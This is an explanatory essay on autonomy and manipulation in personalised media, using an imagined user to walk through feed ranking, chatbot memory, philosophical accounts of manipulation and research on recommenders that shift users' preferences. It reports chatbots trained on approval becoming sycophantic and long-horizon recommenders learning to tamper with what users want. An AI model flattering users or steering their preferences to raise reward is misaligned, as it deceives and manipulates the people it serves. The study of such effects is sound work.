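# Personal autonomy in highly personalised media environments, and how people can keep an outside perspective

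## What is personalised media, and what is autonomy?

Personalised media are services that use data about an individual user to choose or generate content for that user. Many news feeds, video apps and chatbots now work this way. Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs, values and wants. Part of the present debate is an older philosophical question about how a person can be shaped by the world and still count as self-governing.

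Marta is an imagined user of personalised media. At breakfast her news feed leads with the city council's plan to close her local library, because she lingered on two similar stories last week. On the bus a video app plays her one short clip after another, mostly about people who quit office jobs. A month ago the clips were mostly about cooking, and she couldn't say when that changed. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether she should quit her own office job. The chatbot has a saved note that she finds her manager difficult, and its answer starts from that note.

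Nobody forced Marta to do anything that day, and much of it was useful to her. The worry is that after enough such days, her opinion of the council and her wish to leave her job will come more from what kept her watching than from her own reasoning. She may also be unable to tell whether this has happened, because most of what she could check those views against reaches her through the same few apps. The worry may be overblown, since people have long picked up opinions from newspapers and neighbours, and a system with good data on Marta's interests can find her things she would not have found alone.

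### How many people use these systems

The Reuters Institute (2026), in a report that draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social media and video networks have overtaken both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news. In the United States, the shift is sharpest among the young. Matsa (2026), in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*, reports for the Pew Research Center that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

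General use is broader still. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 84% of US adults said they use YouTube. According to Engadget's *The most popular social media platform among US adults*, 52% of adults in Pew's polling use Facebook every day and 48% use YouTube every day. They were still the two most used platforms in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026). Some people use a platform without using its personalised feed, for example by opening YouTube only to search for instructions, so these shares are roughly upper limits on how many people use the feeds.

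Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, and 13% of adults get news from chatbots. One in ten turn to chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

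Estimates of how many people use AI companions, meaning chatbots used for an ongoing emotional relationship, vary a lot. Pew Research Center (2026) found in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* that 4% of US adults use a chatbot for companionship. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reported on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, where 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Both results can be right because the surveys covered different ages and countries and asked different questions. Some companion apps have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

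### How a feed picks a post

Marta's feed comes from a recommender system, software that selects and ranks the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper about feeds and authenticity, describes four stages, following a 2022 account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray.

1. **Moderation.** The platform removes or flags items that break its rules.
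2. **Candidate generation.** A fast filter cuts what may be millions of remaining items down to roughly 500 that could plausibly interest this user.
3. **Ranking.** The system gives each of the 500 a score, which depends mainly on how engaging it predicts the item will be for her.
4. **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the list as a whole. If the top ten posts all come from one account, for instance, it spreads them out.

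The predictions are based on how people similar to Marta have responded to similar posts. Age, location and social connections help determine who is similar, but past behaviour matters most. The groups don't have to match any category people would recognise. For example, a recent novelty sweater purchase might predict Marta's clicks better than her age does.

The ranking stage is where most of the choosing happens, and Brown reproduces a simplified formula for it:

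Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, and dwell time is how long the user stays on the item. The first four terms are predictions of Marta's engagement, meaning her measurable responses. The last three are estimates of what sort of item the post is, and they count against it. Real platforms use many more terms and their own weights.

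Suppose two posts about the library reach this stage. Post A is a local paper's explanation of the council's budget. Post B is an angry clip that accuses the council of selling out to developers. The numbers below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Post A: estimate | Post A: points | Post B: estimate | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
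| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **1.96** | | **2.17** |

The angry clip ranks first. Marta is barely more likely to "like" it than the article, and she would watch it for only six seconds longer. It wins mainly because she is ten percentage points more likely to share it, which is worth a full point of score. Penalties take 2.00 points off the clip and 0.40 off the article. If the clickbait estimate for the clip rose from 0.10 to 0.13, its total would drop to 1.87 and the article would win. So feeds don't maximise engagement alone, but the formula has no term for whether Marta would be glad, next week, to have seen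 the post.

### How a chatbot adapts to its user

A chatbot writes a new reply each time rather than picking from a pool of posts, and data about Marta get into that reply in other ways.

The simplest is the conversation itself. The language model behind a chatbot continues the text it receives, which normally includes the earlier messages in the exchange as well as the new one. If Marta began by calling her manager a bully, that word is part of the input for every later reply, including the one to her question about whether she is treating the manager fairly.

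Stored memory carries this over from one day to the next. Some chatbots save short notes about a user (such as "works in insurance, thinking of leaving") or search old conversations for relevant passages, then add this text to the input of a new conversation. The underlying model can be the same for Marta and her sister, with only the input text differing. Even if a product lets Marta read and delete the notes, she can't easily see how a particular note affected an answer.

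Developers also train the model on user approval. They collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind of reply that people rate highly. This isn't strictly personalisation, because the adjustment applies to everyone. But it can make the model tend towards replies that please, and the history and memory then supply the details of what would please Marta. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI systems often show sycophancy, giving answers that match a user's stated preferences rather than the facts.

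A chatbot is more worrying than a feed in one way, because it can write a sentence to fit Marta, while a feed can only show her what somebody has already made. It is less worrying in that she can ask it for the best case against quitting her job and will probably get a decent one, whereas the clip about the council gives her no way to ask for the opposing case.

### What makes a belief or a want one's own

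Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, starts from two conditions that nearly all theories of autonomy share: liberty, meaning independence from controlling influences, and agency, meaning the capacity for intentional action. Varshney concludes that recommenders clearly deprive users of liberty and often of agency. That conclusion seems too quick, because people are influenced in many other ways. A newspaper editor also controls what readers see first, and Marta's mother has probably influenced her more than any app has. If influence were enough to remove autonomy, nobody would have any. The argument therefore depends on which influences count as "controlling", and the accounts below are different attempts to define that.

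(Psychologists have a more practical approach. Varshney points to a questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which scores people on how well their actions fit who they are, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how resistant they are to control. It's a sensible measure for many purposes. Someone under an influence she hasn't noticed could still score well on it.)

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of desire. A first-order desire is for something, such as a cigarette or another clip. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another clip. As Brown presents Frankfurt's view, a person's will is her own when she acts on desires that she endorses on reflection. The classic failure is the unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing not to want it. Marta, still scrolling at one in the morning and cross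 with herself about it, is a mild case of the same thing. Brown also describes a lawyer who went into law to please her parents. She wants to do her job, at least enough to turn up every day, but on reflection she would rather paint.

Brown therefore objects that feeds learn from behaviour, which is poor evidence of second-order desires. Say Marta stops on a clip for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it, watched it out of loathing, or been drawn in although she thinks such clips are a waste of time. Someone in the room may also have started talking to her. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case and is likely to send her more clips of that kind. Brown proposes recommenders that users can control and that explain their choices.

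A familiar weakness of Frankfurt's account is that it judges autonomy by whether a person's desires fit together, regardless of where the higher-order ones came from. If months of clips about quitting have changed both what Marta wants and what she wants to want, her desires fit together and she counts as autonomous.

Accounts that appeal to reasons handle this better. On these accounts, a person controls a belief or choice if she would reconsider it when the reasons for it changed. Suppose Marta thinks the council is closing the library to sell the land, but the minutes of a meeting show that the roof is failing and there is no buyer. Her belief is under her control in the way that matters, wherever she first picked it up, if the minutes would make her reconsider, but not if she would dismiss them because she has heard the other story a hundred times. This also fits the common intuition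 that an argument that gives Marta a reason leaves the decision with her, while a trick that would work with or without a reason does not. Many definitions of manipulation build on that difference. The hard case is a person who would respond well to the minutes but never sees them, because the problem is in her surroundings and not her reasoning.

Relational accounts start from a person's surroundings and hold that other people help make anyone autonomous, so they don't treat an isolated person as the ideal. Brown gives the example of a mother whose son wants to be an oncologist. She asks how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. He may never have asked himself that, and hearing the question makes whatever he then decides more his own. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that supportive relationships can build people's confidence and encourage them to act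 of their own volition. So whether Marta is autonomous depends less on whether she relies on something outside herself than on what she relies on.

Brown thinks a feed can partly play the mother's role, and cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after noticing how many series with lesbian storylines Netflix kept recommending to her. The recommendations raised a question, which House answered herself. But while the mother can explain why she asked her question, a user rarely knows why an item appeared. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, keeps seeing content for conservative Muslim women, with no explanation. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her conservative relatives, though the cause could simply be the neighbourhood where she lives.

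An outside perspective is information or judgement that the system shaping a person's view did not select, and against which the person can check that view. One example is what Marta's sister thinks of her plan to quit, because the video app's ranking formula did not select it. The sister may still be wrong, or may have been watching the same clips.

### Autonomy, authenticity, agency and epistemic agency

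Writers on this subject use the overlapping terms autonomy, authenticity, agency and epistemic agency. Bengio and colleagues treat autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity is having values and motives that are genuinely one's own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. Brown uses "authenticity" a little more widely, to include understanding oneself. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) uses "epistemic agency" to mean the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs.

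A person can have some of these and lack others. Suppose Marta joins the campaign to save the library. She has loved the place since childhood and on reflection is glad that she does, so her motive is authentic. Nobody stops her from marching or writing to councillors, so she has agency. But nearly everything she believes about the council's plan came through a feed that put the angry clip first and the budget article far down. Her epistemic agency is weak, and she could spend the spring fighting a plan that would have given the library a better building. She is only partly autonomous, because her values are her own but she has had little say over her beliefs. Marta has the reverse problem when she scrolls at one in the morning. She may understand exactly what the app is doing and still not manage to put it down.

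Coeckelbergh borrows an example from the philosopher Bondy about a woman named Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that white people are superior. Later she learns that no scientific evidence supports this. She is free in principle to drop the belief, but Coeckelbergh describes several ways in which AI could make that harder. A political operator could use profiling to target her with racist propaganda. Her feed could leave out dissenting voices without anyone intending it. AI could also make statistical correlations, such as one between skin colour and success in her society, so much easier to find than knowledge of causes that she takes a correlation as support for what she already thinks.

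This thought experiment shows how epistemic agency could shrink, but not how often it does. A sceptic can also ask what "harder" is being compared with. The people Claire grew up among also gave her only one view, without any algorithm, and a search engine might have shown her the refutation years earlier. Whether AI has reduced her epistemic agency depends on what she would have read and whom she would have talked to without it.

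## When does influence become manipulation?

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that wrongs a person by bypassing or misusing her capacity to decide. Philosophers mostly agree that giving someone an honest argument isn't manipulation, but they agree on much less beyond that. The disagreement matters for personalised media because an ordinary video feed manipulates its users constantly on some accounts and hardly ever on others.

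### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late in the summer. She could point out that shoppers stay out later on long evenings, so the team would earn more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she makes her case openly and the team can still say no. Threatening to fire anyone who goes home would be coercion, because it would leave the team only one acceptable option. People who are coerced still understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they gave in.

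Suppose, though, that the manager has no authority to fire anyone and lets the team believe that she has. They now work late because they misunderstand their options, which Susser and colleagues call manipulation. Manipulation doesn't always require a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane could tell him about real recent crashes.

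A nudge is a change in the way options appear that predictably affects what people choose, without banning anything or changing the costs much. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts its healthier food at eye level. In a shorter companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept nutrition labels, which help people think about what they are buying. They find the cafeteria's arrangement plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice, but they say it could still be justified.

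Persuasion, manipulation and coercion don't fit on a single scale with manipulation in the middle, because some influence is none of the three. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Dressing up for a job interview is neither an argument nor a threat, and it doesn't look like manipulation either.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

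Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covert influence on someone's decision-making. It usually works by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides, which could be a common bias, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, or something personal, such as feeling low on Sunday evenings. Under this definition, manipulation must be hidden, but it doesn't have to exploit a weakness. Aiming it at one person's particular weakness makes it more effective, and so more worrying.

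They explain this with two stories about a woman who loves martinis. In one, she shouldn't drink, and her friends parade martinis in front of her until she has one. In the other, different friends hear that she plans to spend the evening drinking. They secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Only the second group manipulated her, even though they did her good. She could see what the first group was doing and allow for it, but she thought the decision to stay sober was her own.

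The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used graphic health warnings on cigarette packs to ask how much must be disclosed, and whether a government must also explain the psychology that makes the warnings work. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess why the warnings are there. But if the public learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce them so that people would drink instead of smoking, they would rightly feel manipulated.

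The hiding also has to be intentional. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that a leaked Facebook document described how to tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "anxious". Facebook denied targeting adverts at those moments, but Susser and colleagues have no doubt that doing so would be manipulative. They think Uber manipulated its drivers with maps that mixed current and predicted demand. They don't object in the same way when Uber tells a driver that she is $10 short of making $330, because she can see what the message is for. They would object if Uber secretly timed such targets to her bills.

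These verdicts mostly seem right. But this account implies that nobody is manipulating Marta, who is scrolling at one in the morning although she knows what the app is doing.

### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his examples, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The guilt trip can be obvious to her throughout. In another example, Zaire, who works in online marketing and is about to turn thirty, sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

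Susser and colleagues reply to cases like these that if Janice can't resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has simply acted on a bad reason. This uses the word "coercion" much more broadly than usual. Nobody forces Marta to watch another clip, and she isn't acting on a bad reason either, since she doesn't think she has any reason to watch it.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would be manipulating her only if she failed to see through him, although he does the same thing either way. That would make the buyer partly responsible, and it would encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. This objection works against a definition that requires the hiding to succeed. It has less force against the concept Susser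 and colleagues use to judge real cases, a "manipulative practice", which is a strategy that one could reasonably expect to manipulate people even if it sometimes fails. The examples of open manipulation are a stronger objection to the claim that manipulation must be hidden.

Klenk's own account has two conditions. A person manipulates someone if

1. he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and
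2. he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why it's worth meditating today, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them regardless, because reminders increase use of the app.

Klenk first called this "careless" influence. The word misled people, because many manipulators plan carefully, so in *Rethinking Manipulation* Klenk (2024) calls it indifference. He also defines manipulation by the function of the influence instead of the manipulator's aim, so that his account can include systems. A recommender system can have the function of keeping people watching even if no employee intended a particular effect on a particular viewer. He thinks YouTube's "watch next" system is manipulative in this sense, because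 it selects videos for their effect and not because they reveal any reason to watch them. His description is slightly too strong for feeds that also rank clickbait and low-quality news lower.

On this account, a parent who turns putting on a coat into a game is manipulating the toddler, and most sellers are manipulating their customers. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is often permissible, so showing that a feed manipulates Marta doesn't yet show that it wrongs her. He lists the risk that the account covers too much, particularly with generative AI, as an unsolved problem.

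### Systems that nobody designed to manipulate

Carroll and colleagues take four elements from existing definitions of manipulation (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and try to apply each to AI systems that might learn to manipulate people without their designers wanting it. They don't settle on a definition of their own.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. For example, a recommender trained to increase engagement could have an incentive to steer Marta into a long video series, since people who have watched four episodes tend to feel they should finish. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's choices through Marta's preferences to its reward, the system has an incentive to alter those preferences. But it may never act on the incentive, perhaps because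 it had too little data to learn how. It could also do something manipulative by chance, without any incentive. The diagram is also hard to draw, because it isn't obvious how to separate Marta's beliefs from her preferences.

Intent is a harder criterion to apply. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which leaves aside whether it has a mind. One proposed test checks whether the system had alternatives and whether, according to its own model of the world, its action served its objective at least as well as any of them. But for many systems, nobody can inspect such a model. Dropping the intent criterion also causes a problem, because a system trying things at random might once do something covert and harmful, and that would count as manipulation even though "accident" seems a better word.

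They think covertness is probably necessary, which puts them closer to Susser than to Klenk. But Marta knows that software ranks her clips without knowing how, and even the engineers don't fully understand how it works. Which of these gaps in knowledge would make the influence covert? Surveys don't settle the question, because users may be wrong about how an app works, and asking whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes.

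Marta would have changed somewhat anyway, so judging harm requires comparing her with how she would have turned out otherwise. The alternative could be clips in random order, clips in date order, a competitor's app or no app at all, and choosing between them is partly a value judgement. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn.

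### Acting on one's own reasons

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) abandons intention as a test of whether feeds manipulate people, finding no good candidate for who or what would have the intention. A company's public statements are poor evidence of what it intends. Each of its employees may truthfully say they never intended the outcome. Whether an algorithm can intend anything is disputed.

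Graff treats wrongful online influence as a kind of negligence. On this view, influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. Similarly, someone who exposes people to asbestos wrongs them even without wanting anyone to fall ill, and nobody has to prove that the asbestos caused a particular cancer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a similar option for the law, in which foreseeable harm could substitute for intention.

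Graff holds that an autonomous person acts on considerations that really count in favour of what she does and that fit her wider commitments. Graff imagines Alice, who has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. She opens a social network and sees many photos of friends at parties, which make her feel that her own life is dull. She then sees an advert for concert tickets and buys two. The system showed her the advert at that point because it had learned that people like her click on such adverts after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

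A feed breaks the first condition when it gives Alice something that only looks like a reason, such as a false news story. It can break the second even when the reason it gives is a good one. A concert is a nice way to spend an evening, but this one appealed to her because of a passing mood and has nothing to do with what she had decided. One evening makes little difference, but if this happens most weeks, she won't learn French, and she may eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who wants to. Feeds may also weaken the abilities that both conditions depend on, for instance by lowering the self-esteem people need to stick to a plan, although Graff concedes that the findings on self-esteem are inconclusive.

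Honestly telling users why they are seeing an advert, as a Facebook feature does, may therefore not be enough to prevent manipulation. If Alice's network showed her a message saying that she seemed to want livelier evenings, she could consider whether that was true, and might agree, but the advert could still keep distracting her from her French.

The second condition may be too strict, though. Many good things start as interruptions. Alice, for example, might come home from the concert wanting to learn the guitar. Graff accepts that people's commitments should change with experience, but gives no clear test for whether a commitment has changed in this way or been gradually worn down.

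### The accounts on four cases

Suppose Marta, still wondering whether to quit her job, meets four influences in one week. Her friend Dana tells her to leave, pointing out that Marta has been miserable since spring and has six months' savings. Late on Sunday she sees an advert for a course on escaping office life, which the advertiser's system timed for when her behaviour suggested she was low. Her video feed keeps showing her clips about quitting because she watches them to the end. A chatbot calls her plan brave and well thought out, because people rated answers like that highly during its training.

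| | Is it hidden influence? | Is it indifferent to reasons? | Does it put autonomy at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's advice | No | No, if Dana wants Marta to see the reasons | No |
| Targeted advert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, with heavy use |
| Flattering chatbot | Unclear | Probably | Probably |

The advert is manipulative on every account, assuming that Marta can't tell why it appeared when it did. Dana isn't manipulating Marta, even if she happens to catch her at a bad moment. In a similar case from Graff, Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert while she is feeling insecure. Her decision may be no better reasoned than it was with the advert, but Brandon didn't know about her mood and would have written anyway. The network, by contrast, showed her that sequence of posts because of its effect on people like her.

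The accounts differ on whether the feed manipulates Marta. She knows roughly why she gets these clips, so little is hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, whereas on Klenk's account the feed manipulates her every time she opens it. Graff's approach seems the most useful here because it locates the problem in what happens to Marta over months and leaves open whether to call that manipulation.

The chatbot is harder to judge. Marta may well take the praise for an honest assessment, so something is hidden from her, but perhaps nobody hid it on purpose. Recent research on chatbots doesn't settle the matter. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, which might let an accidental flatterer off. *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also from 2026, describes covert optimisation for an aim that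 the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. A chatbot with secret instructions to sell Marta the course would meet both descriptions. One that merely learned to please would meet the *Hidden Puppet Master* description only as long as its users don't suspect it, which will become less true as people learn that chatbots flatter. (A companion app that made its users feel guilty for logging off would be more like Janice's father.)

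### Hasn't everyone always been shaped by others?

Other people influence everyone, and they influenced Marta long before any feed did. Critics of feeds therefore have to explain how a feed's influence is different.

Susser and colleagues agree that nobody is free of influence. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person is only "part author" of her life. They compare online manipulation with telling girls that women are better suited to careers other than medicine. Hearing this seriously limits what those girls go on to choose. But nobody aims it at one particular girl using information about her, and it's often hard to tell who benefits, whereas it's easy to tell who profits from a targeted advert. These differences are real, but they don't show that the newer influence is worse. The contrast also fits custom better than family. Marta's mother has aimed her influence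 at Marta for decades, and probably knows her weak points better than any advertiser does.

Graff answers a related objection from the philosophers Nys and Engelen. They argue that accidental features of people's surroundings constantly lead them away from good reasoning, so there was often no autonomous choice for a feed to undermine. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a feed is morally wrong if it is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Graff admits that the asbestos comparison holds only if people are generally better placed to exercise autonomy away from social media. Graff supports this factual claim mainly by reasoning about how the systems work, so whether the objection succeeds still depends on empirical evidence.

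Still, personalised media does seem new in some ways. Any good salesman adapts to the individual, but a feed can draw on signals that no salesman would catch, such as cursor movements, and it can adjust every time Marta opens the app. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this "hypernudging".

Scale is a clearer difference. A manipulator working in person can get to know only a limited number of people, while Susser and colleagues noted in 2019 that Facebook had more than two billion monthly users. *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* relays the claim that recommender systems influence people for over two hours a day, more than their spouses, children and close friends do. But hours are a poor measure of influence, since ten minutes with her sister could change Marta's plans more than a month of watching clips.

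Digital platforms can also influence people without their noticing. Susser and colleagues compare them to eyeglasses, which people look through and forget they are wearing. Like platforms, newspapers didn't explain their choices, but a regular reader got to know a paper's politics. Marta didn't notice when her clips moved from cooking to quitting.

The lack of a shared version may matter most. Marta's neighbour can read the same front page as she does, and a rival paper can attack it, but nobody else saw her sequence of clips or her conversation with the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who argues that this already causes problems in consumer protection. The usual tests are based on how a reasonable person would understand an advert, and they don't work when a company aims the advert at one individual at one point in her day. The company may also produce so many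 versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later when someone needs to see them.

Each of these features has a precedent. A family adapts to each member in private, but it reaches only a few people, and most of them also hear from teachers, friends and newspapers. The press reaches millions, but it gives them all the same words, so readers can discuss what they have all read. A large personalised system adapts to each person in private across a whole population at once.

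## How can a system change what its users want without anyone intending it?

A recommender system trained to maximise reward over weeks or months can score higher by changing what its users want than by giving them what they already want. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who have them click more reliably. If certain items move users towards those tastes, training will favour those items, even if nobody at the company has thought about users' tastes changing.

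### The next clip and the next ten

Suppose Marta's video app can show her two kinds of clip, and it scores each clip by how much of it she watches. She always watches 60% of a cooking clip. She watches 50% of her first clip about quitting an office job, but her interest grows with each one, and she watches 10 percentage points more each time until she reaches 90%.

| Viewing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
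|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: score for this clip | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cooking: total so far | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | **6.0** |
| Quitting: score for this clip | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Quitting: total so far | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | **8.0** |

An app that picks whichever clip is expected to score higher right now will choose cooking every time, because cooking scores 0.6 and quitting scores 0.5. Marta never sees a quitting clip, so she never acquires a taste for them. The formula that ranked the two posts about her library works this way, since its engagement terms all concern her response to the post being ranked. An app that maximises the total score over ten viewings will choose quitting from the start, because the totals are level after three clips and quitting is ahead from the fourth.

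Nobody has to program this. Engineers can build such an app with reinforcement learning, in which software tries sequences of actions and training adjusts it towards those that earned the most reward. With enough users like Marta, sequences that begin with quitting clips would earn more. The software doesn't need any representation of her tastes, and the engineers only asked for more viewing in the long run, which seems much like asking for satisfied customers.

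An app that optimises only for the next clip can still change what Marta wants by accident. Recommenders often show some items just to test whether users like them. If Marta happened to get two quitting clips as tests, the next one would score 0.7, and the app would then choose quitting clips over cooking clips. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a similar case mathematically in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their algorithm treats tastes as fixed, but its recommendations steadily pull users' tastes towards the items shown. It can polarise users without any planning, especially if it strongly favours items that have already done well.

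Limiting a system to optimising for the next click doesn't stop it from changing what users want, and it can make some things worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but gradually teaches users that the recommendations are poor. A system that optimises over a longer period would avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer periods. But a longer period creates other incentives. In another of the paper's examples, Bob hates conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. That video also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after it, so it has a net gain from the third video onwards. The paper concludes that no choice of time period removes every incentive to influence users.

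### Estimating the change before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that, before releasing a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change its users. A preference shift here is a change in what a user wants caused by what a system shows them.

In this set-up, a list of numbers represents a user's preferences at a given time, and another list represents each item. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to that user. If Marta's numbers are 0.6 for cooking and 0.5 for quitting, a clip purely about cooking is worth 0.6 to her. Her numbers are part of an internal state that the company never sees. This state can change each time she receives a new set of items, with probabilities that depend on her current state and on the set. The company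 sees only what it offered and what she picked. She is more likely to pick items she values more, but she doesn't always pick the best one.

The researchers estimate the hidden preferences by training a model on past records to predict each user's next choice. The model must first estimate the user's current preferences and then use that estimate to predict the choice. The researchers can then pair the model with a recommender that no real person has used. The recommender offers a list, the model simulates a choice, and the process repeats so that the researchers can see what the simulated preferences become.

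They also need some way to tell whether the result is bad. They don't try to define a bad shift. Instead they name a few "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to cause much trouble, and treat anything far from these as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all from the user's starting preferences. Another is "natural" change, which they approximate by asking how preferences would develop if the user received random items. The distance from a safe shift is

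Distance = sum, over the items the user chose, of (value under her actual preferences at the time − value under the safe preferences)

For Marta, ten quitting clips are worth 8.0 by her changing taste but 5.0 by the taste she started with, so the distance is 3.0. Ten cooking clips are worth 6.0 by both tastes, so the distance is zero.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because researchers can't look up the true preferences of real ones. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose under three recommenders, judged by three sets of preferences.

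| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long run, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by driving users' preferences towards one small region. What users chose was worth roughly nothing by their original preferences. The next-choice recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider this drop of about 30% slight, although the paper does.

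The strength of the penalty matters too. If Marta's app added the clips' value under her current taste to their value under her starting taste, the quitting clips would still score higher than the cooking clips, 13.0 to 12.0. The app would have to weight her starting taste more than twice as heavily as her current taste before it went back to showing cooking clips.

Those results assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the researchers used their estimated model instead, it still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overrated the harmful long-run recommender. It estimated the value of that recommender's items, judged by users' starting preferences, at 1.28 instead of the true −0.08. The researchers also built the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences. The simulation is therefore a fair test of the measuring method, but it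 can't show how often real recommenders behave this way.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who raised it in 2019. They define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating users' opinions through its suggestions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. Their test compares the strategy the system learned with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on what users wanted afterwards. If the two would ever recommend different things, the system exploits user tampering. Marta's ten-clip app fails this test, because it would have shown her cooking if her interest in quitting clips had stayed at 0.5. Like Graff's account of wrongful influence, the test doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

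They then ran a simulation in which a system recommended 30 political articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user, from strongly left to strongly right. Drawing on studies of polarisation, they assumed that articles from the other side make people more inclined to click on their own side's articles.

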